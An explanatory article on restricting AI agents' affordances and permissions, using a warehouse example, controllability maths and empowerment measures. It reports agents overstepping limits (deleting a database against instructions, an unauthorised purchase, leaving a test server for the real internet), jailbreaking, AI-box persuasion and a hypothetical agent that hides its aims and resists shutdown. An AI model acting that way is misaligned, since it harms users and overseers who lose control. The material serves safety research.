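# Limiting what an AI agent can change in computing and physical environments

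## What an agent can change, and what decides it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, usually over many steps and without a person directing each one. Agents write and run software, answer customers, place orders and drive cars. Whoever deploys an agent also decides, carefully or not, which files it can open, whether it has an internet connection, how much money it can spend and which machines it can operate. Restricting these things is one of the oldest ways to make computers safer. It is appealing for AI agents because even their developers cannot fully predict what they will do, and an effective restriction limits them whatever they try.

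Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study such limits as protection against accidents, misuse and, in the most extreme case, loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. These researchers have borrowed much from computer security, and as a result their terms are somewhat inconsistent. In this literature, "capability" has at least three meanings and "affordance" at least two.

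### Agents, state variables and a warehouse

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent, all of which involve influence on the surroundings. It concludes that something unable to affect its environment is not an agent. The oldest definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser added that an agent acts over time and in pursuit of its own agenda. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues adds that nobody specified the system's behaviour in advance.

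One can break those surroundings down into *state variables*, features of the world that can take different values, such as the content of a file, the balance of an account, or the temperature of a room. An agent acts by changing the values of some of them. Its *scope of control* is the set of changes its actions can make to the state of the world. This definition also covers changes to people. For example, an agent with an email account can change whether a supplier believes that an order is genuine, which is a state variable, though a hard one to measure.

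An agent might run a refrigerated warehouse for a company that stores frozen food. It can read the stock records but not edit them. It can also write to the order database, email suppliers, spend up to 5,000 euros a day and set the thermostat, which is normally at −18 °C. It cannot open the doors, because they work by a hand switch that isn't connected to any network. The agent's degree of control varies even among the things it can affect. It determines the exact contents of an order and the thermostat's setting, but it only influences the air temperature, which changes slowly and, on a hot day with a lorry at the loading bay, does not fully reach the set temperature.

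### Affordances and permissions

The email account, the database connection, the payment account and the link to the thermostat are the agent's *affordances*. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can influence the world. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a later Apollo report on loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition.

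*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" differently, to mean the extent of an agent's possible actions and with it the agent's capacity to create the outcomes it seeks. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. It describes this person as having zero affordances and being unable to act on the world, however intelligent they are.

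The comparison shows that intelligence alone cannot change anything, but it is slightly inaccurate medically. Most people with the syndrome keep some control of their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that an AI system in a closed computing environment similarly keeps some affordances as long as human operators interact with it. It would have no affordances only if nobody read anything it produced.

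Apollo's sense of "affordance" is the more practical of the two. An operator can list an agent's resources and remove those the task doesn't need. Nobody can determine the full extent of the agent's possible actions from that list, because what an email account makes possible, for example, depends on who receives the emails and what they do next. "Scope of control" roughly describes that full extent, so "affordance" can refer to the resources alone.

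A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. Stix and colleagues distinguish the two with examples of two systems, neither of which will post to a social media site. One can connect to the site and read posts but has no permission to publish, while the other has permission to publish but cannot reach the site. In the warehouse, the agent has a connection to the stock records but permission only to read them. If a manager gave it permission to open the doors whenever it saw fit, it still could not open them, because the hand switch has no cable.

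The Apollo definition of a permission, from Stix and colleagues, combines what a system is authorised to do with what its developers have enabled it to do. An agent may be able to do things it isn't authorised to do. A database account that rejects every write command stops the agent from writing, whereas an instruction not to write works only if the agent complies. Stix and colleagues recount two incidents from 2025 in which agents went beyond their instructions. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, a user asked Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods. Both systems had the access they needed, so only instructions and training could have stopped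 them. Stix and colleagues class both cases as "deviation", their term for harm that is small and easy to contain, well short of loss of control. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about catastrophe, but stronger evidence that instructions alone are a weak way to limit an agent.

How much any of this matters depends on the *deployment context*, which in the Apollo report means the intended use together with the particular environment. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army and one that works inside an active targeting system are both in a military environment, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. Similarly, if the warehouse agent moved to a building full of vaccines with the same affordances and permissions, a wrong thermostat setting would do much more harm than spoiling peas.

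### Capability, propensity and autonomy

Affordances, permissions and deployment context all lie outside the AI system. Stix and colleagues call them extrinsic factors and recommend that policymakers start with them, because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let a system cause loss of control, what smaller abilities make those up, or at what level they become dangerous. An operator can cut off an internet connection without settling any of these questions. Two intrinsic factors also affect what an agent can change.

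*Capability* is what a system can do when it is well prompted and well equipped, whether or not anyone allows it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". So a model stored unused on a disk can still have the capability to hold a conversation.

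*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" differently, to mean actions, such as running code or searching the internet, that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. An agent that loses its browser therefore loses a capability in this sense, whereas in Apollo's terms it keeps the capability and loses an affordance. Computer security has a third, much older meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access an object. "Authority token" is a clearer name for that ticket in discussions that also involve AI.

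*Propensity* is what a system tends to do in real use. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that usually refused requests for harmful content politely. Users who "jailbroke" it, by finding wording that got round the refusals, obtained the content anyway. The model had been capable of producing the content all along, but its propensity to refuse had hidden this. Similarly, if the warehouse company's agent runs for a year without sending a supplier a forged invoice, the company has learned something about the agent's propensity but almost nothing about whether it could write a convincing forgery.

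*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as separate from how much the system can change, though people often confuse the two. They adapt a six-step scale of autonomy from the car industry, running from systems that can act only as their principal (the person or people they work for) dictates to systems that perform every task with no oversight. Systems in the middle do most of the work alone but wait for human input on critical decisions. They call influence on the world "efficacy" and grade it on its own scale. A chess program on an isolated computer can play thousands of games against itself with no human involvement and alter nothing beyond the board. A trading program that waits for a human click before each order has little autonomy, but each order may move millions of dollars.

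Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them on the market. They call an environment "mediated" when an agent can reach the outside world only through human intermediaries, as the recommending adviser does through its client. Mediation lowers an agent's influence only as far as those intermediaries exercise judgement. A client who checks each recommendation limits which trades go through. If the client approves everything within seconds, the recommending adviser can bring about nearly the same trades as the executing one.

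### Granted scope and actual scope

An agent's *granted scope* is the set of changes that those who run it, such as the company that owns the warehouse, meant to allow. This seldom matches its *actual scope*, which is the set of changes the agent can bring about, directly or through others, with the access, ability and time it has.

The thermostat is the simplest example of a mismatch between granted and actual scope. Suppose the managers expect the agent to move the setting by a degree or two around −18 °C to save electricity at night. The manufacturer of the control interface also supplies fruit stores, so the interface accepts any value from −30 to +10 °C, and nobody at the company thought to enter a narrower range. A setting of +10 °C is outside the granted scope but inside the actual one, and a weekend at that temperature would ruin the stock.

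The agent can open the doors only indirectly, and a list of its affordances would not mention them. But warehouse staff press the switch when a delivery arrives, so if the agent orders a delivery for six on Tuesday morning, the doors will open at about that time. The company presumably meant to allow this, as long as it needs the delivery. It did not mean to allow the agent to email a night watchman and ask him to leave the doors open until a repair crew comes. If the agent's mail account can reach the watchman and he believes the email, the open doors are also within the agent's actual scope.

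An agent's actual scope can also be narrower than what it is allowed to do. The company may allow the agent to chill one hall to −25 °C for a shipment of tuna when the compressor can only reach −22 °C, or to negotiate with Polish suppliers in Polish when it writes Polish badly. Such shortfalls make the agent less valuable to the company but are otherwise mostly harmless.

If G is the granted scope and A is the actual scope, then A \ G is the set of changes the agent can make although nobody meant to allow them, and G \ A is the unused allowance. Suppose the company issues a stricter policy but leaves the agent's access untouched. Provided the agent's instructions do not physically prevent anything, G shrinks while A stays the same, so A \ G grows. The policy may still do some good through the agent's propensities, if the agent tends to follow what it reads, but it removes nothing from what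 the agent can change. Even a perfect match between A and G would not make the warehouse safe, because an agent can stay within the granted scope while spending its 5,000 euros every day on peas that no one will eat.

Sharkey and colleagues arrive at a similar distinction from the side of the AI system, with three nested sets of behaviours:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any affordances whatever. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot.
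- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances at hand. Without an internet connection, browsing the web is not among them.
- *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. The authors' example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but, given a web browser, could find a calculator page and get the sum right.

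Reachable capability is the concept closest to actual scope, because both count the second step, in which a system uses one resource to get another. Stix and colleagues give a more worrying example than the calculator: a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of access. The two concepts still differ, because Sharkey's sets contain behaviours while a scope contains results. For example, emailing the watchman is one behaviour, but it may change a great deal or nothing, depending on how the watchman responds.

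For the same reason, no one can write down an agent's actual scope in full. Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider "every action that the affordance could enable", along with its bad consequences. An operator could do this for a thermostat in an afternoon, but an email account enables too many actions to list, so the operator has to settle for an estimate, preferably one that is too wide rather than too narrow. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions, so the estimate could go out of date while the agent is running.

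Computer scientists encountered this gap well before language models. Mark Miller's doctoral thesis on secure programming distinguished a program's permissions, the objects it may directly use, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs that act on its requests. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, proposed formal ones for a small model programming language. It also distinguished current bounds from eventual ones, much as Sharkey and colleagues later distinguished contextual from reachable capabilities. Formal definitions are possible in this case because the researchers know the rules governing every object in the language, whereas no such rules exist for people such as night watchmen.

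### From access rules to tool-using agents

Much of the present vocabulary was in place by 1975. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial separates permission to read from permission to write, and defines a program's or user's "domain" as the set of objects it can currently access directly. The tutorial also includes the rule of least privilege, by which every program and user should work with the least access the job requires. Two glossary entries fit agents especially well. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use some data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which leaves room for a human to judge whether the access is necessary. The approval button that many agents now show their users is a prescript. However, the tutorial was concerned with people misusing computers and with programs written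 by other people, where a programmer, possibly a malicious one, had written down in advance what each program would do.

Early proposals to confine AI adopted the idea of a sealed compartment, but an AI inside one might still persuade its operator to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this through role play over text chat. He played an AI locked in a computer, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and in each of the first two rounds the gatekeeper agreed to let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so the exercise establishes little more than that one person can sometimes persuade another. But it did identify the operator as one of the AI's affordances, and Bengio and colleagues cite Yudkowsky on this point.

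For some years afterwards, it was still natural to look for the danger in robots. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggested that lawmakers might restrict their rules to systems that can interact physically with their environment through robotic hands or other actuators, on the grounds that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm. That argument depends largely on the word "directly", since systems without bodies can still cause physical harm indirectly. Another criterion in the paper, whether a system makes decisions itself or only suggests them to a human, has held up better.

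Language models with tools made the physical criterion outdated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that large companies began rushing to build agents on such models in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic enabled its model Claude 3.5 to look at screenshots, move a cursor and click, which let it use more or less any program a person can use. The business software firm Salesforce aimed to have one billion agents in service by the end of 2025. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a model's influence may vary hugely with the environment and tools its users build around it, so the same model can hold harmless conversations in one product and operate bank accounts in another. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues responded to the trend towards agents by proposing a "Scientist AI" whose only actions would be to compute the probabilities of answers to questions.

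Industry has mostly done the opposite. Agents in 2026 routinely run code, search the internet and edit documents, alone or in large teams. A warehouse agent with a mailbox, a spending limit and a thermostat would be among the more limited ones.

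## Full, partial and no control over a variable, and how to measure it

The warehouse agent fully controls what goes into an order and has no control over the weather. It has some influence over whether the doors stay open at night, because the night watchman sometimes leaves them open when it asks. *Partial control* can mean either that an agent controls some variables but not others, or that it influences a single variable unreliably. Control engineers have a test for which variables an input can move, and information theory provides a measure of how reliably it moves them. Neither was designed for AI agents, and the results are easy to misread.

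### Reachable sets and the controllability test

An agent's *reachable set* contains all the states it can bring about from the current state within a given time. Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Controllability and state transfer*, work out this set for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values and the input. Real buildings are only roughly linear, but a small linear model of one hall in the warehouse is enough to show the method.

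Let s be the thermostat setting, r the air temperature in the room and w the temperature outdoors, all in degrees above or below their usual values. The usual setting and the usual air temperature are both −18 °C, so s = 2 means a setting of −16 °C. Every hour the agent chooses an input u, and an hour later the variables are:

- s' = u
- r' = 0.8r + 0.1s + 0.1w
- w' = w

So the agent fixes the setting outright. The air keeps most of its earlier deviation and picks up a tenth of the setting's and a tenth of the weather's. The weather stays as it was. (The coefficients are invented, and they describe a leaky hall with weak cooling.)

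To find out what the agent can move, follow a single push. Everything starts at its usual value, and the agent raises the setting by one degree for one hour. The state (s, r, w) becomes (1, 0, 0). An hour later the setting is back to normal but the air has warmed slightly, giving (0, 0.1, 0), and the hour after that it has begun to cool again, giving (0, 0.08, 0). Engineers write the system as x' = Ax + Bu, where A contains the weights between the variables and B the direct effect of the input. The three states are then B, AB and A²B, and side by side they form the columns of the *controllability matrix*:

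```
1    0     0
0    0.1   0.08
0    0     0
```

Any state that the agent can reach from the usual one is a sum of multiples of these columns. The third column is 0.8 times the second, so only two columns are independent and the matrix has rank 2. Full control of three variables would require rank 3. The agent can bring the setting and the air temperature to any pair of values, but it cannot change the weather, because the weather's row contains only zeros. Adding columns for later steps would not raise the rank, because in a linear system with n variables, any state that the agent can reach at all can be reached within n steps.

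When the rank falls short, the part that can't be controlled may be a combination of variables rather than a single one. In one of Lall's examples, a spring and a damper connect two equal masses, and the only input is the tension between them. The tension moves the masses by equal and opposite amounts, so their centre of mass doesn't move. Similarly, if the warehouse agent could transfer pallets between two halls but not order or ship any, it could change the stock in either hall but not the total.

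The rank test also assumes that inputs are unlimited. In the model, the agent could bring the hall to +2 °C within two hours, but only with a setting of 182 °C. The actual interface allows settings only up to +10 °C. If the agent holds the setting there in ordinary weather, the air eventually settles at −4 °C. In a heatwave 20 degrees above the usual temperature, it settles at +6 °C. So whether the agent can bring the hall above freezing depends on the weather, the one variable it cannot affect.

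Lall's notes also give a graded measure, the minimum "energy" needed to reach a state, which is the sum of the squared inputs rather than physical energy. Moving the setting by one degree takes 1 unit. Moving the air by one degree within two hours takes a ten-degree change of setting, or 100 units. With unlimited time, the figure falls towards 36, because the agent can spread the change over many hours. An agent with more time can therefore get further with small inputs, which matters when an operator limits the size of each action but not the number of actions.

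Reaching a state is also different from staying there. The agent can produce a moment at which the setting is +10 °C and the air still −18 °C, but the air then starts to warm. For useful work an agent usually has to hold a state. For damage it is often enough to reach one briefly, since peas that have thawed are still spoiled after they freeze again. (Reachable sets are also the basis of relative reachability, a penalty on side effects, and of the safe sets that engineers compute for machines.)

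The test's biggest weakness is that it relies on equations that somebody wrote down, which may be wrong. The equation w' = w is an assumption, though a safe one. Suppose an engineer adds a variable d for the loading doors, which are operated by a hand switch. No cable reaches the switch, so the engineer writes d' = d, and the test shows that the agent has no control over the doors. But the agent can still email the watchman and ask him to use the switch, and the equation leaves out anything people might do.

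### Empowerment, or control in bits

The watchman responds less predictably than a thermostat, so a measure of the agent's influence over him has to account for chance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) treats an agent's influence as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output. Influence is greatest when one can work out from the reading exactly which action the agent took, and zero when the readings look the same whatever the agent does.

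The calculation starts from entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which measures in bits how uncertain a variable S is. Knowing the action A usually reduces that uncertainty, and the reduction is the mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Empowerment* is the largest value it can have under any way of choosing among the actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel. The action A can be a sequence of n actions, in which case S is the reading after the last one. Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and artificial creatures, not as a safety measure, and summed up the drive as keeping one's options open.

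Take one yes-or-no variable, a door that is either open or shut:

- If the agent has full control of the door, its empowerment is 1 bit. The door's state can be uncertain by at most 1 bit, and the action removes all of that uncertainty.
- If control fails one time in ten and leaves the door in the opposite state, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits.
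- If the door opens and shuts regardless of what the agent does, empowerment is 0.

A 10% failure rate reduces measured control by nearly half a bit because someone who finds the door open can't tell whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If failures are recognisable, for example because the door jams halfway, control is 0.9 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes such a case, in which a person's attempts succeed nine times in ten and otherwise end in a separate failure state.

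Unreliable control also improves quickly if the agent can check the result and try again. If it tries once more whenever the door is in the wrong position, the failure rate drops to one in a hundred and empowerment rises to 0.92 bits. A second retry raises it to 0.99 bits. The standard definition doesn't capture this improvement because it is "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react to what it sees. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) mention a closed-loop version that allows for feedback, and an example in which feedback increased empowerment, in their introduction to the subject, also titled *Empowerment*. Language-model agents read the result of each step before taking the next one, so the closed-loop version fits them better.

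A channel that carries few bits can still be dangerous. Suppose the watchman leaves the doors open on 30% of the nights when the agent emails him to ask, and never otherwise. The capacity of that channel is only about 0.18 bits, because a shut door reveals little about whether the agent sent an email. The company would care much more about the 30% chance that an email gets the doors left open.

When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, so it measures the size of the reachable set as the agent sees it. In the standard demonstration, an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells can move in one of four directions or stay still at each step. Over five steps, Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where the agent starts, which correspond to about 11 reachable cells from the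 most cramped position and 46 from the best.

### Time, senses and knowledge

The same agent in the same hall can score very differently depending on how far ahead one looks. In the thermostat model, only warming counts, and the agent can choose any setting from −18 °C to the interface's limit of +10 °C. The weather is normal, and a thermometer shows the air temperature to the nearest degree.

| Hours ahead | Warmest air the agent can cause | Possible readings | Bits |
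|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18.0 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −15.2 °C | 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | −8.6 °C | 10 | 3.32 |
| 24 | −4.1 °C | 15 | 3.91 |

An evaluator who looks one hour ahead would conclude that the agent has no control over the air, because a new setting takes an hour to have any effect. Over a day, the agent can produce any of 15 readings. If an engineer capped the setting at −16 °C, as the managers intended, only two readings would be possible after a day, or 1 bit. This is a rare case where the granted scope and the actual scope can be measured on the same scale.

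The growth isn't always this smooth. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) notes that empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough for the agent to reach an object it can manipulate. At shorter horizons, the object doesn't affect the value. Lengthening the horizon can bring the object within reach, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially. The maze agent has 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. A very long horizon also makes the measure less informative, because an agent that can get from any position to any other within the horizon has the same score everywhere.

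Empowerment in its original form counts only changes that the agent itself can perceive, which makes it poorly suited to safety. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent cannot sense the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as though there were no box. If it can sense the box, its empowerment is higher nearby, although its actions have the same effects. By this definition, an agent that controls the thermostat but has no thermometer has no control over the air temperature, even when it warms the air enough to thaw frozen peas.

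Anyone limiting an agent should therefore count the changes that people care about, whether or not the agent notices them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) gives a version of the measure for linear systems in which a matrix picks out the variables to count. In the hall model, picking the weather gives zero and picking the air gives a positive number, in agreement with the rank test. This version needs some sensor noise and a limit on the strength of the inputs, since a perfectly measured continuous variable could carry unlimited information. The formula is for a single agent and, as the paper notes, does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

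An agent's control also depends on what it knows. For example, a corridor light may have a switch at each end, either of which turns it on or off. Suppose the agent can work one switch but cannot see the other, which staff leave up half the time. The light is then equally likely to be on whichever position the agent chooses, so the agent has 0 bits of control. If it can see the other switch through a camera, it has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general result that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment and often raises it. An operator who gives an agent read-only access may therefore increase the agent's control without giving it any new way to act.

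### Options and stakes

Bits measure how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much those outcomes matter. For example, large cold stores often use ammonia, a toxic gas, as a refrigerant. An agent that can open or close one ammonia valve has 1 bit of control over it. An agent that can separately keep or delete each of a million old product photos has, given enough time, a million bits. If one agent could do both, removing its access to the photos but not the valve would reduce its total control by 99.9999% but make the building hardly any safer.

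Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result of this kind for AI assistants that try to maximise a person's empowerment. In their example, the person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. Under one assistant policy, the person gets seven switches that don't help with any of the goals. They can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Under the other policy, the person can reach whichever goal they have, but their empowerment is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore offer the useless switches. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

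An alternative is to count goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a form of this measure that takes the probability that the person would attain each goal on a list if they tried, applies an exponent of at least 1 to each probability, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. Under this measure, the useless switches contribute nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the approaches in less contrived settings by generating 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Empowerment and a score based on attainment tended to rise and fall together, but their rankings often differed.

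These papers are about preserving human power. To limit an agent, an operator could instead fill the list with outcomes to avoid, such as an ammonia leak or an empty bank account, and estimate how likely the agent would be to cause each one if it tried. This is much closer to what the operator wants to know. But somebody has to think of the outcomes beforehand, and the main advantage of counting bits was that it didn't require this.

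There may be no single right number for control. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of ranking situations by the power they give an agent, and finds that many pairs cannot be ranked under any of them. It also considers a numerical measure, which is the highest probability the agent could give a set of possible outcomes, averaged over all such sets. For the door, full control scores 0.75, control that fails one time in ten scores 0.70, and no influence scores 0.50. The unreliable control, which lost nearly half its value in bits, scores only 0.05 less than full control here. The paper also gives counterexamples to this measure, in which an agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to prefer the situation with the lower score.

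This is less of a problem for limiting an agent than it sounds. If the company closes the agent's payment account and changes nothing else, the agent can do only things it could already do, so its scope is narrower by any sensible measure and no calculation is needed. The company needs a number, or at least a judgement about the stakes, only when it has to choose between restrictions, such as removing the agent's access to the thermostat or to the mailbox.

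### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel bring in the stakes by grading the environment as well as the agent's influence within it. At the bottom of their scale of influence, an agent can only observe. A constrained or "minor" impact is typically local, temporary and limited to a few parameters, while an intermediate one is substantial and lasting. A comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. They divide environments into simulated ones, which have controlled boundaries and can often be reset, mediated ones, where the agent works through people, and physical ones, where it acts on tangible objects directly. Together these give an efficacy level from E.0 to E.5:

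| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The warehouse agent belongs in more than one cell. Its emails work through suppliers and staff, so they belong in the mediated row, at E.2 for routine messages and perhaps E.3 if a bad order could fill the halls for months. The thermostat is physical. If the agent only ever moves it by a degree or two, as the managers expect, the impact is constrained and the level is E.3. But the agent could also set it to +10 °C and ruin the stock, a substantial and lasting change that makes the level E.4. The level depends on whether one grades the granted scope or the actual scope, and the actual scope is better for deciding how much oversight the agent needs.

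The matrix has no obvious row for agents that write directly to a company's order database, trade shares or delete live data. These agents have no human intermediary, handle no tangible objects and are not in a simulation. Much of what current agents do is of this kind. The equal grades are also questionable, since a program with complete control over a simulated world and an agent that can slightly adjust a freezer's thermostat both get E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as heuristics for use in advance, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

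In a footnote, they propose measuring the degree of impact by empowerment, which they describe as a value between 0 and 1 and attribute to Klyubin and colleagues. They call impact constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67 and comprehensive above 0.67. But the 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues contains no such scale. Its values are in bits and have no fixed upper limit. Its experiments produced figures such as 4.322 and 4.000, which are the maximum possible for sensors with 20 and 16 different readings.

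Dividing each value by its maximum would give a scale from 0 to 1. The agent with 4.000 bits, which only moves around a grid, would then score 1 and count as having comprehensive impact. So would an agent that controls one light switch, if the switch were the only variable measured. Such a share depends heavily on what the total includes, and the footnote gives no reason for putting the boundaries at a third and two thirds. The verbal descriptions of the four levels are more useful than the numbers.

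### Estimates for language-model agents

For most language-model agents, nobody can write down a matrix A or a table of probabilities, but researchers can count affordances. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) automatically classifies and tracks the popularity of 177,000 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to data sources, browsers and other software. A survey like this can show what kinds of access agents are getting across the economy, including whether their tools only read information or also change things. It doesn't measure how much any particular agent changes with those tools.

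Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate influence from records of what agents did. Their method, EELMA, uses triples of an observation, the action the agent then took and an observation from some steps later. A language model turns these texts into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out nearly the same. The researchers then train a network to pick the real later observation out of a batch of unrelated ones, once from the earlier observation alone and once with the action added. The improvement from adding the action gives an estimate, in bits, of how much the action influenced what came later.

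They first tried the method on two text-based games, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the correct values directly. The estimates followed those values closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The games also showed how much an agent's actual scope depends on its own ability, which a list of permissions leaves out. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agent's score on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid and the available moves were the same. Agents also scored lower relative to the theoretical maximum on larger puzzles.

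Results were mixed in more realistic tests. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, higher empowerment correlated with better performance in three of the four areas but not on the shopping site, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, larger models had higher empowerment on airline tasks, but smaller models had higher empowerment on retail tasks, which all the models nearly always failed. The smaller models made up many invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which the method counted as influence.

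In one of the supposed failures, which is more relevant to safety, Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the imitation Reddit site but had a fairly high empowerment score. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test server and gone to outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard the score as artificially inflated, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill at the task. But the high score was a correct warning for anyone who wants to know what an agent can affect, because the agent could reach the real internet when it was supposed to stay on the test server.

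They also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. They changed the shopping site's administration page so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, given a short memory, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative score comes from the approximation, since true mutual information cannot be negative. When usernames and passwords were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for passwords, perhaps because a valid username achieves nothing without the right password. The method was given no information that logging in was important, so a monitor could in principle use it to detect an agent acquiring new powers that its designers had not thought to list.

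However, the method measures influence under the agent's actual behaviour, whereas Klyubin and colleagues took the maximum over all possible behaviour. An agent that never tries a door gets the same score as one that finds it locked. A low score may therefore reflect limited access, limited ability or the agent's tendency to leave things alone, and only a score that is low because of limited access would stay low if the agent's behaviour changed. Song and colleagues add that empowerment does not capture indirect influence on the beliefs and decisions of others. The warehouse agent's email to the night watchman is an example of such influence.

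## The argument that limiting what an agent can change limits catastrophe

An agent without access to a payment account cannot spend money, whatever its goals are. A record of good behaviour gives no such assurance, because the agent's behaviour may change. Several researchers have built on this difference to argue that narrowing what agents can change lowers the risk of catastrophe. Assembled from its main sources, the argument has four premises:

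1. For AI to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, a system must have affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together.
2. Cutting any one of these far enough is therefore sufficient to prevent it.
3. Operators can see and restrict affordances and permissions now, whereas researchers do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level.
4. The restrictions hold against the agent they are supposed to bind.

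If all four are true, people can prevent this kind of catastrophe without finding out their agents' goals. The argument often comes with a separate claim that capping the changes an agent can make also caps the damage, whether the cause is malice, error or misalignment (goals that differ from those the developers intended).

"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of outcomes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 40 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. They class eight as "bounded": the damage is great, but people can eventually contain it. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. The other four, which include human extinction, are permanent or nearly so.

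### Three conditions for losing control

The first premise comes from Bengio and colleagues, who adapted it from talks by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. They call the three conditions the pillars of agency. Affordances, in the broad sense, are all the actions a system can take. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, while a classifier that only learns the probability of each label has no preference among the labels. Intelligence includes knowledge, memory and the ability to reason.

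The argument is about an AI agent that resists being switched off. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a capable agent may come to protect itself, first by hiding its aims and later by making sure that nobody can stop it. If it has no robots, it might pay people to act for it, covertly influence leaders or hack infrastructure. The agent would need goals to have a reason to do any of this, intelligence to plan it and affordances to carry it out.

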